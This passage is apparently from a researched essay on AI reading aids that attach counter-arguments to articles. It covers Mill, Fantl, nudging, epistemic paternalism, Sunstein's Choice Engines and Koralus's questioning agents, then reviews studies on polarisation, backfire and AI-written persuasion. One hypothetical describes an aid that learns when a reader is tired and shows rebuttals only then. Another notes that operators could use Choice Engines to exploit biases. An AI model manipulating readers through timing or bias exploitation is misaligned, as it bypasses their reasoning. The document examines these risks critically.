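A more serious problem is that people who only think they know could follow the same rule. An anti-vaccine campaigner could ignore every correction on the grounds that it must be misleading. Fantl compares his rule to the statement that if a gun is empty, it is safe to shoot, which is true even though someone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty may kill a person by relying on it. He acknowledges that his book is an incomplete guide because it offers little on when people know they are right. The gun comparison defends the rule's truth, but the rule is still of little practical use, because people who are wrong often feel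 as sure as people who are right. Stoutenburg concludes that Fantl's argument leaves a choice between dogmatism and scepticism about ordinary controversial claims. Some scepticism is usually appropriate for the claims in opinion articles, since few readers know, for example, whether a particular minimum wage would reduce employment in a particular city.

Readers may have reasons to open a rebuttal even when they know it is misleading. Fantl grants that people can engage with an argument they don't intend to accept, for instance to understand the person making it. He worries about the effect on that person, since pretending to be open-minded is deceptive and admitting that one isn't can be insulting. Software removes most of this difficulty, because a reader who opens a margin note with their mind made up deceives nobody. Fantl's argument therefore doesn't undermine Mill's point about understanding.

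There is also a social reason to read the other side. Miriam McCormick argues in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024) that when potentially harmful false beliefs are spreading, others have good reason to engage with at least some of the people who hold them. Fantl's reply describes a friend who believes the QAnon conspiracy theory and wants a point-by-point response to a list of websites. A reader who has never encountered the arguments will find it hard to give such a response.

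### Expert disputes and lost time

Laypeople often can't judge an expert dispute. If two epidemiologists disagree about how to adjust a sample, a rebuttal that reports the disagreement won't help most readers resolve it. Mill wrote that on any matter that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people are incapable of judging it for every one who can. He considered the suggestion that ordinary people should leave difficult objections to specialists, and replied that nobody could know the specialists had answered them unless critics were free to raise them. His reply is a good defence of free speech, but it doesn't show that laypeople must read the objections themselves.

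A better reply is that readers can use an objection without deciding who is right. They may learn that a dispute exists, or that the columnist left out most of the experts on one side. They can also judge the parts of an article that aren't technical, such as whether a quotation is accurate, or how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for better pay. On the technical questions they should usually defer to experts, as Levy and Enoch both argue. Readers who side with whichever epidemiologist they read last would be better off not reading the rebuttal.

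Reading objections also takes time. At ten sentences a minute, the reading speed Forethought assumes, a six-sentence rebuttal to each of an article's ten claims adds six minutes. Everyone dismisses most counter-arguments unread. Ballantyne notes that Aristotle's library, large for its time, held about 400 books, whereas anyone with a phone now has access to far more arguments than they could ever consider.

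It makes sense for readers to seek counter-arguments selectively. The devil's advocate, one of Mill's examples, argued only against candidates for sainthood, whom the Catholic Church considered only occasionally. Readers can likewise save the effort for beliefs that they are unsure of and that affect what they do. For the same reason, an aid that picked out the two strongest objections to an article would probably help more than one that answered every sentence, though readers would depend on the software to rank the objections well.

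### Counter-arguments nobody asked for

Readers may have good reason to want a counter-argument, but that does not necessarily give anyone else the right to show them one. Much of the debate concerns nudges, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous in 2008. A nudge predictably changes what people do by changing how their options are arranged, without forbidding any option or making it much more costly. Placing salads at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* (2026) objects that Thaler and Sunstein's description is too broad, because it covers both measures that exploit automatic habits and measures that give people something to think about.

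An AI rebuttal does some of each, since its text offers reasons while its colour, position and timing work on the reader's attention. Enoch shows how timing can be troubling with the example of someone who knows that their partner is more agreeable after a good meal, raises the subject of holidays only then, and gets the destination they wanted. An aid that learned when a reader was tired and showed its rebuttals only then would be doing something similar, even if every rebuttal was sound. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes nudging as triggering people's dispositions to decide by rules of thumb, and connects this with the worry that nudging undermines their ability to reason well.

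Levy thinks critics have exaggerated the conflict between nudging and reason. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he defends "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, a health agency might release its findings through a news channel that sceptical viewers won't reject out of hand. A critic could object that evidence is equally strong whoever reports it, so choosing the messenger must work on something other than reason. Geoff Keeling argued that Levy had failed to show that these nudges respect autonomy. Levy replied in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways.

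Levy's later paper, *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, goes further. It argues that well-designed nudges don't bypass reasoning, because they present reasons to mental mechanisms designed to respond to that kind of reason. On this view, refusing to nudge can threaten autonomy by depriving people of good reasons.

If Levy is right, a highlight on a doubtful sentence gives the reader a reason to look at it again. But it is a good reason only if the software highlights selectively and is usually right. A nudge to reason also has to make people more responsive to genuine evidence, so drawing attention to a bad rebuttal doesn't count as one. Whether an aid fits Levy's description therefore depends largely on its accuracy, which its designers can't assume.

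Epistemic paternalism goes further than most nudges. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defines it as interfering with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, to make them epistemically better off, for instance by giving them more accurate beliefs. Courts do this when they keep hearsay and a defendant's past convictions from jurors. *Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) argues that such interference is sometimes justified because people overestimate their own reasoning. They can see why others should use reasoning aids, but tend not to see why they should too. If so, the people who most need counter-arguments may be the least likely to switch them on.

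This is a weakness in voluntary aids, but paternalists can overestimate their own reasoning too. *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025) argues that paternalists need to be in an unusually strong epistemic position, which most are unlikely to reach. A court has to be right about a few kinds of evidence, but a company whose software comments on every article has to be right about tax, vaccines and foreign policy. In the company's favour, its software adds arguments and hides none, whereas Mill objected to people who settle a question for everyone else and keep the opposing case from them.

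### Sunstein's "Liberal AI" and its critics

Sunstein has since extended the case for nudging to AI. *Liberal AI* (2026) proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that would help consumers make decisions and that the law would authorise or require. They could make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to harm their future selves. They could also adapt to what each person cares about and leave them free to choose something else. An earlier paper, *Brave New World?* (2025), allows that the engines might nudge consumers, or even require them, to take account of the harm their choices cause others. Sunstein acknowledges that self-interested or badly informed operators could use the engines to exploit people's biases, and thinks legal safeguards are necessary.

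The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the freedom to opt out isn't enough, even if the engines work as intended. Sunstein draws on Mill's argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. An AI system that knew those circumstances better would weaken this argument. *Brave New Nudge* emphasises Mill's comparison, elsewhere in *On Liberty*, of judgement to a muscle that develops only through use. A woman who accepts an engine's recommendation may get a better car than she would have picked. After a decade of accepting its advice on everything important, she can still refuse, but may no longer have the judgement to know when she should.

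The essay also raises the question of who decides what people would choose if they had enough information and no biases. For example, it is partly a value judgement whether eating cake at ten in the evening is a lapse or a preference, and the engine would make that judgement for people.

The prediction that people will lose their judgement is less certain than the essay suggests. Someone who lets software compare cars may put the effort they save into a decision they care about more. The essay's evidence comes from students and programmers, not from people choosing products or reading articles. Its argument is stronger against an aid that gives verdicts than against one that gives counter-arguments, since a counter-argument leaves the reader something to judge. The worry about who sets the standard applies to both kinds of aid, because someone has to decide which sentences a well-informed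 reader would doubt.

### Questions instead of steering

*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Philipp Koralus, 2025) proposes that AI systems should question people instead of steering them. The Cosmos Institute funded the work, and Koralus shares its suspicion of nudges. He is especially worried about personalised ones, because people who each receive a different nudge have no shared experience to discuss or complain about. If an aid showed each reader different rebuttals, nobody could easily tell whether it was harsher on one party's columnists.

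Koralus takes his model from philosophy. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. A tutor asks about someone who looks at a stopped watch that reads twelve and believes, correctly, that it is noon. Most people conclude that this person doesn't know the time, so the student will probably give up the definition. Koralus considers this change of mind the student's own, even though the tutor's question prompted it, because the student made it by their own standards.

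Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. Roughly, a judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering any question from an appropriate range. He doesn't expect anyone to ask all of these questions, because that would lead to paralysis. Scientists needn't rule out that a demon is deceiving them, and a person enjoying dinner with friends needn't wonder about a better dinner elsewhere. People only have to respond when a relevant question comes up.

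This standard also explains how true information can steer people badly. Koralus imagines ordering dinner in a hurry. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would choose the same after an hour's thought. A banner advertising the area's most popular dish makes him afraid of missing out, so he orders something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection. A prominent rebuttal could have the same effect if readers accepted it because it was prominent.

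Questions can also steer readers. An aid might ask, "Would the jobs figure change if the study had included firms with several branches?" That question contains most of a rebuttal, and a reader who doesn't know the study can't answer it without more information. Koralus recognises that a manipulator can imitate a philosopher, so he requires the system itself to seek the truth. He also wants users to control the system, and its questions to come from communities of truth-seekers that users choose to join. But conspiracy theorists regard themselves as truth-seekers, and someone who took questions only from them might reach a very stable false belief. Koralus accepts that two people can be in equilibrium and still disagree. His proposal therefore aims at beliefs that readers have reasoned out, which needn't be true or moderate. He describes the features such a system would need, but hasn't tested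 whether one helps people reason better.

### Off, on or locked

Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, divides the debate over paternalism into three camps, which would each set up a reading aid differently. Antipaternalists would leave it off until the reader asks for it. Libertarian paternalists, who favour nudges, would turn it on and let the reader turn it off. Coercive paternalists, who favour mandates and bans, would lock it on.

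An aid that is off by default raises the fewest objections about autonomy because it shows counter-arguments only to people who want them. But it will miss the overconfident readers whom Ahlstrom-Vij has in mind. Sunstein has argued that nudges are inevitable because every choice has some setting, which would make "off" a nudge too. Koralus objects that Sunstein uses "choice architecture" so broadly that even a full moon counts, and that a planned arrangement differs from one that nobody designed. His objection is reasonable for a newspaper that never considered offering an aid, but a company that has built one must pick a setting, and either setting will influence its readers.

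An aid that is on by default reaches far more people. But readers may keep it because it was already there and not because they judged it useful, and Enoch raises the same concern about workplace pensions. A pension default can settle a person's choice for years, though, while readers can accept, reject or ignore each rebuttal. Leaving the aid on by default seems fairly harmless if it has an obvious off switch, the rebuttals are good, and they stay closed until the reader clicks.

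The program could also ask readers whether they want counter-arguments. Koralus discusses forced choice, in which people can't continue until they pick an option, and accepts that doing this for every decision would exhaust them. A single question when readers first open the program would take a few seconds, though its wording could still favour one answer. Asking once is probably best for a general audience, because it reaches people who would never look for the feature and still lets them decide.

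An aid that readers can't turn off is the hardest to justify. If nobody consulted them, it is epistemic paternalism by Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, though a mild form if they can look away. Enoch describes a man on a diet whose son takes away his dessert. The son is helping him live by his own commitments, but if the man insists on eating it, the son has denied him the final say. A reader who asked last month for protection against their own bias, but wants to read without the aid today, is in much the same position. Readers who can't turn the aid off also can't avoid its mistakes.

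Schools may be an exception. Mill admired the medieval disputations, which were meant to ensure that pupils understood the opposing opinion as well as their own. A teacher who locks the aid on for one lesson can read the rebuttals beforehand and discuss the bad ones with the class.

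## When reading the other side drives people apart

Readers who see both sides of an argument can end up further apart than they began. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) made this worry famous with *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, an experiment on 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. The researchers gave them all the same two made-up studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

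The students rated the quality of each study from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study on their side an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave −0.3 to the study on their side and −2.1 to the other. This is biased assimilation, which means judging evidence that fits one's view as stronger than equally good evidence against it. Supporters also reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

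Each student first saw only a study's result, and both groups reported shifting their views in the direction of that result. They then read about the study's methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. After reading these details, supporters said that even the study against deterrence had left them 0.7 points more in favour. The extra detail may have given them more to find fault with. If so, expanding a one-line rebuttal into a full argument could make it less persuasive to the readers it is meant to challenge.

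### Uneven scrutiny

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, ran two experiments on how this happens. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more ways to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

The effect of this bias on a reader's opinion depends on what they read. As an invented example, suppose a supporter of a policy is 67 per cent sure that it works, which is odds of 2 to 1. A study in favour doubles their odds, but an equally good study against divides them by only 1.25. After reading both, their odds are 2 × 2/1.25 = 3.2 to 1, or 76 per cent. An opponent with the opposite bias would go from 33 per cent to 24 per cent. But if the supporter reads only the study against the policy, their odds fall to 1.6 to 1, or 62 per cent.

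Biased assimilation can therefore cause a two-sided presentation to strengthen both readers' views. On its own, it can't explain backfire, in which a person holds a belief more strongly after seeing an argument against it. A biased reader gives the argument too little weight, but even that should weaken the belief slightly.

Scrutinising contrary evidence more closely than supporting evidence may be a sensible way to use limited time. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, contrasts it with Kripkean dogmatism, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people dismiss contrary evidence without examining it (Fantl's rule about misleading arguments is similar to this dogmatism). A supporter of the death penalty who reads that murders fell in states that abolished it may think hard and notice that unemployment fell there too. Lower unemployment could explain the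 fall in murders, so the study is now weaker evidence for the supporter than for someone who hasn't thought of this. If opponents scrutinise contrary evidence in the same way, both sides can believe what their total evidence supports and still move apart. Scientists behave similarly when they check an instrument after a surprising reading but not after an expected one.

However, people who know that they check only one side's studies should expect the unchecked ones to contain similar flaws, and should trust them less. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes Kelly's claim as one about practical rationality. Checking only one side's studies can be a sensible use of time and still leave a reader overconfident.

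Dorst (2023) defends polarisation on different grounds. His argument concerns ambiguous evidence, which leaves people unsure how they should respond to it. Someone who looks for a flaw in a study and finds one knows how to respond, but someone who finds nothing can't tell whether the study is sound or they missed the flaw, so they should respond more cautiously. People who mostly look for flaws in the other side's studies can therefore predict that they will drift towards their own side, even though each search is worth doing.

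If Kelly or Dorst is right, two readers moving apart doesn't show that either reasoned badly. AI reading aids might then also help readers scrutinise both sides more evenly. An aid can put objections beside a column that a reader agrees with and would have accepted without much thought, which makes their scrutiny more even provided that they don't treat the objections more harshly than the column.

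### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that discussions of social media have confused epistemic bubbles with echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble, other relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident, as when someone's friends all share articles from the same newspaper. In an echo chamber, members have discredited outsiders, so they have met the other side's arguments but expect the people who make them to lie.

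The remedies differ too. Nguyen holds that mere exposure to evidence can break a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber. For example, a radio host might tell listeners for years that the press will attack him for speaking the truth. When a newspaper then criticises him, his prediction seems correct, and they trust him more.

People inside an echo chamber may be reasoning carefully from what they have been taught. *From belief polarization to echo chambers* argues that they may not be wrong to seek one out, since it could be their best defence where misinformation and deception are systematic. It also accepts that echo chambers are often a problem for the group as a whole.

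### How distrust can reverse an argument

Under Bayes' rule, two people can hear the same report and change their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose a source reports that a policy fails, and readers aren't sure whether the source is reliable or hostile. A reliable source would report this with probability 0.2 if the policy works and 0.8 if it doesn't. A hostile source would report it with probability 0.8 if the policy works and 0.4 if it doesn't, perhaps because the source is a rival party that attacks the government hardest when the government is succeeding.

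Reader A gives the policy a 0.4 chance of working and the source a 0.8 chance of being reliable. A should expect the report with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 if the policy works, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 if it doesn't. After hearing the report, A's belief that the policy works should be (0.4 × 0.32)/(0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.72), or about 0.23. Reader B gives the policy a 0.6 chance of working at the start and trusts the source much less.

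| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the policy works, before | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Trust that the source is reliable, before | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of the report if the policy works | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Chance of the report if it doesn't | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Belief that the policy works, after | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Trust that the source is reliable, after | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.45, although both have followed the rule exactly. A second report of the same kind would take A to about 0.16 and B to about 0.75. B also trusts the source less after hearing from it, as Nguyen would expect of someone in an echo chamber.

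A and B diverge because they trust the source to different degrees. If B trusted the source as much as A does, B would fall from 0.60 to 0.40, and the two would end up slightly closer together. With these numbers, any reader whose trust is below 0.4 will move away from the report, whatever they thought of the policy beforehand.

This happens only if B holds the fairly extreme view that a hostile source is more likely to report failure when the policy works than when it doesn't. If B instead thinks a hostile source is merely biased, and reports failure with probability 0.8 whether or not the policy works, B's confidence that the policy works falls from 0.60 to 0.56. Ordinary distrust makes people discount what they hear, but they have reason to conclude the opposite only if they believe the source is systematically wrong.

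*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that two ideally rational people can move further apart after learning the same finite body of evidence, and that even an endless stream of shared evidence doesn't guarantee they will avoid this. But the result doesn't establish how often real readers distrust a source enough to move apart in this way. A structured counter-argument should also depend less on trust than a bare report, because readers can check its grounds.

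### How often arguments backfire

The original death penalty experiment is weaker evidence of polarisation than its fame suggests. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated its procedure with 118 people online and got similar results. Each side rated the study it agreed with about three points higher than the other. Supporters reported becoming more supportive by 2.58 points, and opponents reported becoming more opposed by 3.06. Guess and Coppock argue that the original results are real but don't establish polarisation.

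One reason is that the students in 1979 estimated their own change of mind. Researchers who instead compared opinions measured before and after did not find polarisation. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a paper on beliefs about violent video games, found that people's actual attitudes moved slightly closer together, if they moved at all. People who have just defended their side in an essay, as the students had, may use a question about how their views have changed to restate their position.

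The other reason is that the experiment had no control group, since all the students read both studies. Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved towards the position their evidence supported. Their ratings still showed biased assimilation, so people can evidently call a study poor and still be influenced by it.

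Mixed evidence polarises some people, an outcome that *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* calls "real but infrequent". The paper distinguishes this from a change that can look similar, in which someone with no settled view adopts a moderate one. An average that includes both groups would overstate how many people became extreme.

*Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) traces a similar history for research on backfire. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that correcting the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction strengthened the belief among some conservatives. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce the effect. A replication of Nyhan and Reifler's later experiment on flu vaccines also failed. Alexander Coppock found across many survey experiments that people on opposite sides of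 an issue change their views in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when they get the same information.

This parallel movement should reassure anyone who fears backfire, but it doesn't bring people together. If readers at 70 and 30 on a 100-point scale both drop 5 points after reading a rebuttal, they are still 40 points apart.

Climate sceptics are a harder test, since many of them distrust the scientists and journalists who write about climate change. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 sceptics read either one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or an unrelated article. Those who read about climate change became more convinced that the problem was urgent, by 0.23 standard deviations. The shift was only 0.07 on an index that also covered support for policies, personal action and a donation, so the articles changed sceptics'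 beliefs more than their willingness to act.

### Weeks of exposure to the other side

A single article might be too mild to provoke anyone. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) tested a month of exposure, and is probably the best evidence that reading the other side can make people more extreme. In October 2017 the researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media outlets and campaign groups on the other side, though participants didn't know this when they agreed. Participants could earn more by taking weekly quizzes that checked whether they were reading the messages.

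At the end, participants answered ten policy questions, which the researchers combined into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who had been offered the liberal account scored 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who hadn't (p = 0.008). Democrats who had been offered the conservative account scored 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

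The shift of 0.12 points is about 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly half of what usually counts as a small effect. Bail and colleagues also estimate a shift of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. The statistical method attributes the whole group's shift to the people who complied, so the estimate grows almost automatically when fewer people count as compliant. The larger estimate therefore doesn't show that people hardened more the more they read, and the 0.12 figure is safer to rely on.

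The difference between the parties is also less certain than it looks. The result was statistically significant for one party and not for the other, but this does not establish that the parties differ. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the gap between them at about 0.1 points, with statistical significance near the usual threshold. The researchers predicted before the experiment that conservatives would be more prone to backfire, which counts in favour of the finding.

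The cause of the shift is unknown. It might have come from seeing more politics of any kind, rather than the other side's in particular. It might also have come from the people in the feed, who were mostly prominent figures and more partisan than ordinary voters. The liberal account also retweeted many women and members of ethnic minorities, and Bail and colleagues couldn't rule out that some Republicans were reacting to them.

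Another team tried to provoke backfire with more extreme material. The team paid American liberals to read political articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze for twelve days, and conservatives to read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. Participants read one article every other day, pasted in its web address and wrote a short reaction. By the end, 505 people remained in the reading group and 279 in the control group.

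The readers, including those with strong party loyalties, didn't become more extreme on the economy, climate change, guns, immigration or Donald Trump's presidency. Their affective polarisation towards the opposing party didn't rise either. Some became slightly more hostile to people who disagreed with them on particular issues, such as immigration, but these effects disappeared after a correction for the number of tests. Fewer than one in ten reactions contained uncivil language, and one Democrat came away with "a new grain of respect for Trump".

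This is useful evidence because the sites are among the most partisan in American media. However, participants could choose which articles to read and may have avoided the most annoying ones. Six articles are also far less reading than a month of tweets, and an experiment of this size could miss an effect as small as the one among Republicans on Twitter.

Political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested heavier exposure to the other side. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that they recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. These viewers watched an average of 14 hours of Fox News a week in prime time. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 of them received $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and the other 459 did not. The paid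 group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that this group had to pass quizzes on the programmes to get their money, and answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

By the end, the viewers who switched were 5 percentage points more likely than the others to accept that long COVID exists. They were also 10 points less likely to believe that supporters of Joe Biden, Trump's opponent, were happy when police officers were shot, according to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022). Their rating of Trump dropped by about 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a standard scale for how warmly people feel towards someone. They became more likely to agree that if Trump did something wrong, Fox would not report it. But their attitudes to policing, race and climate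 change were largely unchanged, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted.

These viewers resembled the people Nguyen describes. They had heard Trump attack CNN's honesty for years, and they began with a low opinion of it that didn't improve, but they still learned from it. In terms of the calculation above, they seem to have treated CNN as biased but not as systematically wrong. Broockman and Kalla's explanation also fits a bubble better than an echo chamber. They found that each channel left out facts that would embarrass its own side, so viewers who switched to CNN saw information that Fox hadn't covered.

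Lempinen also reports that two months later, most of the participants had stopped watching CNN and the changes in their opinions had faded. This is unsurprising after only a month of news, but it suggests that lasting change is unlikely without continued exposure.

The design can't separate the effect of watching more CNN from the effect of watching less Fox. An AI reading aid adds counter-arguments to an article without removing anything, so it might have a weaker effect. The experiment also didn't test CNN viewers who switched to Fox. The published version appeared in 2025, and PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* summarises its conclusion as being that participants learned about the topics CNN covered and moderated their attitudes on them.

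Studies in other settings also provide evidence against backfire. In Ghana, researchers randomly assigned commuter minibuses to play live pro-government talk radio, pro-opposition talk radio, neutral radio or no radio. Passengers who heard the other side's station became more moderate, while those who heard their own side's station did not polarise. Another researcher had Facebook users subscribe to news outlets from the other side. The users came to dislike the opposing party less, but their opinions on policy stayed the same.

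Exposure has a less clear effect on trust in the other side's outlets. *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* (2021) argues that partisans dislike these outlets partly because they rarely see them and rely on inaccurate stereotypes, which exposure can correct. In *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022), participants used an online news portal for a week. A feed that included outlets from the other side weakened Democrats' belief that Fox News was unfair, but did not change how Republicans saw the liberal channel MSNBC.

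### Facts, arguments and insults

The experiments with television and Twitter mixed facts, opinions, tone and the speaker's identity. Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025) tested the effect of facts alone in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*. They randomly assigned some of 1,011 participants to receive a large set of credible facts about gun control, some supporting each side, and paid them modestly to learn the material. Participants learned facts supporting both sides and became more moderate, and the change was still visible a month later. If they had used only the facts on their own side, as in the example of the biased reader, both sides' views should have hardened.

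People may have learned the uncomfortable facts only because they were paid to. Other topics may differ, and a more moderate view of gun control is not necessarily more accurate. Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that presenting both sides naturally drives people apart.

In the most direct test for AI reading aids, Velez and Liu had a language model write arguments for each person. They wanted to know whether earlier studies had missed backfire because they used issues that participants didn't care much about. They asked people to name a political issue they cared about deeply and state their position on it. GPT-3 turned each answer into a survey question and wrote arguments for and against the position. People were very sure of these views, averaging 97 out of 100 for certainty in the first experiment.

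In two experiments, participants read four short arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts. They scrutinised the arguments unevenly, dismissing the opposing ones in about 25 per cent of their comments on them, compared with 9 per cent for the supporting ones. But neither experiment found polarisation. Where people's certainty changed, it was slightly lower among those who had read opposing or mixed arguments, by around a tenth of a standard deviation. Polarisation didn't appear even in conditions where the researchers encouraged people to think about the arguments in light of their existing beliefs instead of asking whether the arguments were true.

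The third experiment used a stronger treatment, a passionate rebuttal one paragraph long. People who read it agreed with their own stated position 0.51 points less on a seven-point scale (0.26 standard deviations) than people who read an unrelated text. Their certainty did not change. The effect on agreement was larger among people who knew more about politics. Many theories of motivated reasoning predict the opposite, because they hold that knowledgeable people are better at defending what they already believe.

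Velez and Liu then told the model to be hostile. Someone who wanted free public college might read that it was time to "stop expecting handouts and start taking responsibility for our own education". Because most people had already given the highest possible answers on the old scales, the researchers added measures of how willing people were to defend their position in public, for instance in an interview or a campus speech, and how willing they were to make sacrifices for it. In the fourth experiment, with 2,017 people, the hostile paragraph raised willingness to defend the position by 0.19 points and willingness to make sacrifices for it by 0.18.

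The fifth experiment compared hostile and civil arguments with 1,922 people. The hostile argument again increased willingness to bear costs, by 0.20 points, but had no effect this time on willingness to defend the position. The civil argument reduced willingness to defend the position by 0.22 points and had no clear effect on willingness to bear costs. Velez and Liu conclude that vitriol was "uniquely polarizing". This is a little strong, since only willingness to bear costs showed polarisation this time. For willingness to defend the position, hostility mostly seems to have cancelled out the moderating effect of a civil argument.

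It is also debatable whether these measures capture belief. Someone who has just read an insult may be more willing to give a speech defending free college without thinking it a better policy than before. Readers who become more combative could still do political damage, but becoming combative is different from reasoning one's way to a more extreme opinion.

### Why the results differ

Studies that find divergence and studies that don't often measure different things. The death penalty experiment asked people to describe their own change of mind, and the polarisation disappeared when change was measured directly. The Twitter and CNN experiments also conflict less than they appear to, because people can change their beliefs about particular events without changing their policy positions. Bail and colleagues asked about general policy positions, whereas Broockman and Kalla found their clearest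 effects on specific beliefs about topics in the news. The viewers who switched to CNN hardly changed their views on policing, race and climate change.

The length of exposure explains less, since both experiments lasted about a month and one found a slight hardening of views while the other found moderation. The format may matter more, because the CNN viewers heard the other side's case in hour-long news programmes, which had time to report facts, rather than in tweets. They also gave up some of their usual source, while the Twitter users had the other side's messages added to their feeds. Nobody has run an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

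Hostility is the only cause researchers have deliberately varied, and the effect was mixed. It could explain the Twitter result if the retweeted messages were often contemptuous, but that is a guess. The experiment with extreme partisan sites counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because articles on those sites are hostile too, yet reading them didn't harden readers' views. The target may matter, since an article on Breitbart attacks Democrats in general, whereas the hostile paragraphs attacked something the reader had written a few minutes earlier.

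By this reasoning, a civil rebuttal in the margin has a low risk of backfiring because it responds to the columnist, not the reader. The risk is higher in a debate feature such as ArguMentor's, which attacks the reader's own opinion. Developers can instruct a model to be polite, then test whether it stays polite when the user is rude.

Trust is harder to control. Most of these experiments used paid volunteers who had agreed to read or watch something. People who think that every message from the other side is a trick are probably less likely to sign up, and the calculation predicts that these are the people who will move away from a rebuttal. A few of them could also go unnoticed in an average. If 10 per cent of readers moved 5 points away from a rebuttal and the rest moved 2 points towards it, the average would still shift 1.3 points towards it. A study of a reading aid could look for such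 readers by asking participants, before they see a rebuttal, how much they trust the company that wrote the software.

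## How AI-written counter-arguments change attitudes and confidence

When a language model argues against someone's political opinion, that person usually moves slightly towards the model's side. Velez and Liu found this with GPT-3. Later experiments with newer models, live conversations and several styles of argument give a better idea of what affects the size of the shift and how long it lasts.

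### How far opinions move

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, asked whether the style of an argument matters when its content stays the same. In May 2024 they recruited about 3,700 Americans, half for an experiment on immigration and half for one on how schools handle controversial topics. Some people served as controls. For the rest, GPT-4 argued against their view in one of four ways:

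- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the model drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds.

The first three styles worked about equally well, and the interview was usually the weakest, with no clear effect on views about immigration. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that each style would work better than the one before it. The shifts were roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points between styles.

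To check that the content was constant across the four styles, the researchers had a model summarise each text's main argument in one sentence. These summaries overlapped heavily between styles. The interview was a partial exception because the model offered no information of its own and worked with whatever people said. The interview's poor results suggest that people change their attitudes mainly because they hear reasons they hadn't considered, and that tailoring or conversation adds little.

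A chatbot can also argue for a middle position instead of the opposing one. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans how much the United States should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). Anyone who chose 4 (keep support at its current level) left the experiment. The others chatted for up to six minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions either to persuade them towards 4 or not to influence their opinion. In the persuasion group, 32.8 per cent ended up closer to the middle, compared with 9.1 per cent of the control group. Most people in both groups didn't change their position. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15 per cent in the persuasion group, and the effect size for distance from the middle was about 0.42.

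Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to validate people's opinions and make them more confident. If this hardened their views, the comparison would exaggerate the persuasive chatbot's benefit. That doesn't seem to have happened, since slightly more of the control group moved towards the middle than away from it. People who used the persuasive chatbot were also slightly less confident afterwards, but the comparison of confidence is less trustworthy because the control chatbot was instructed to make people more confident.

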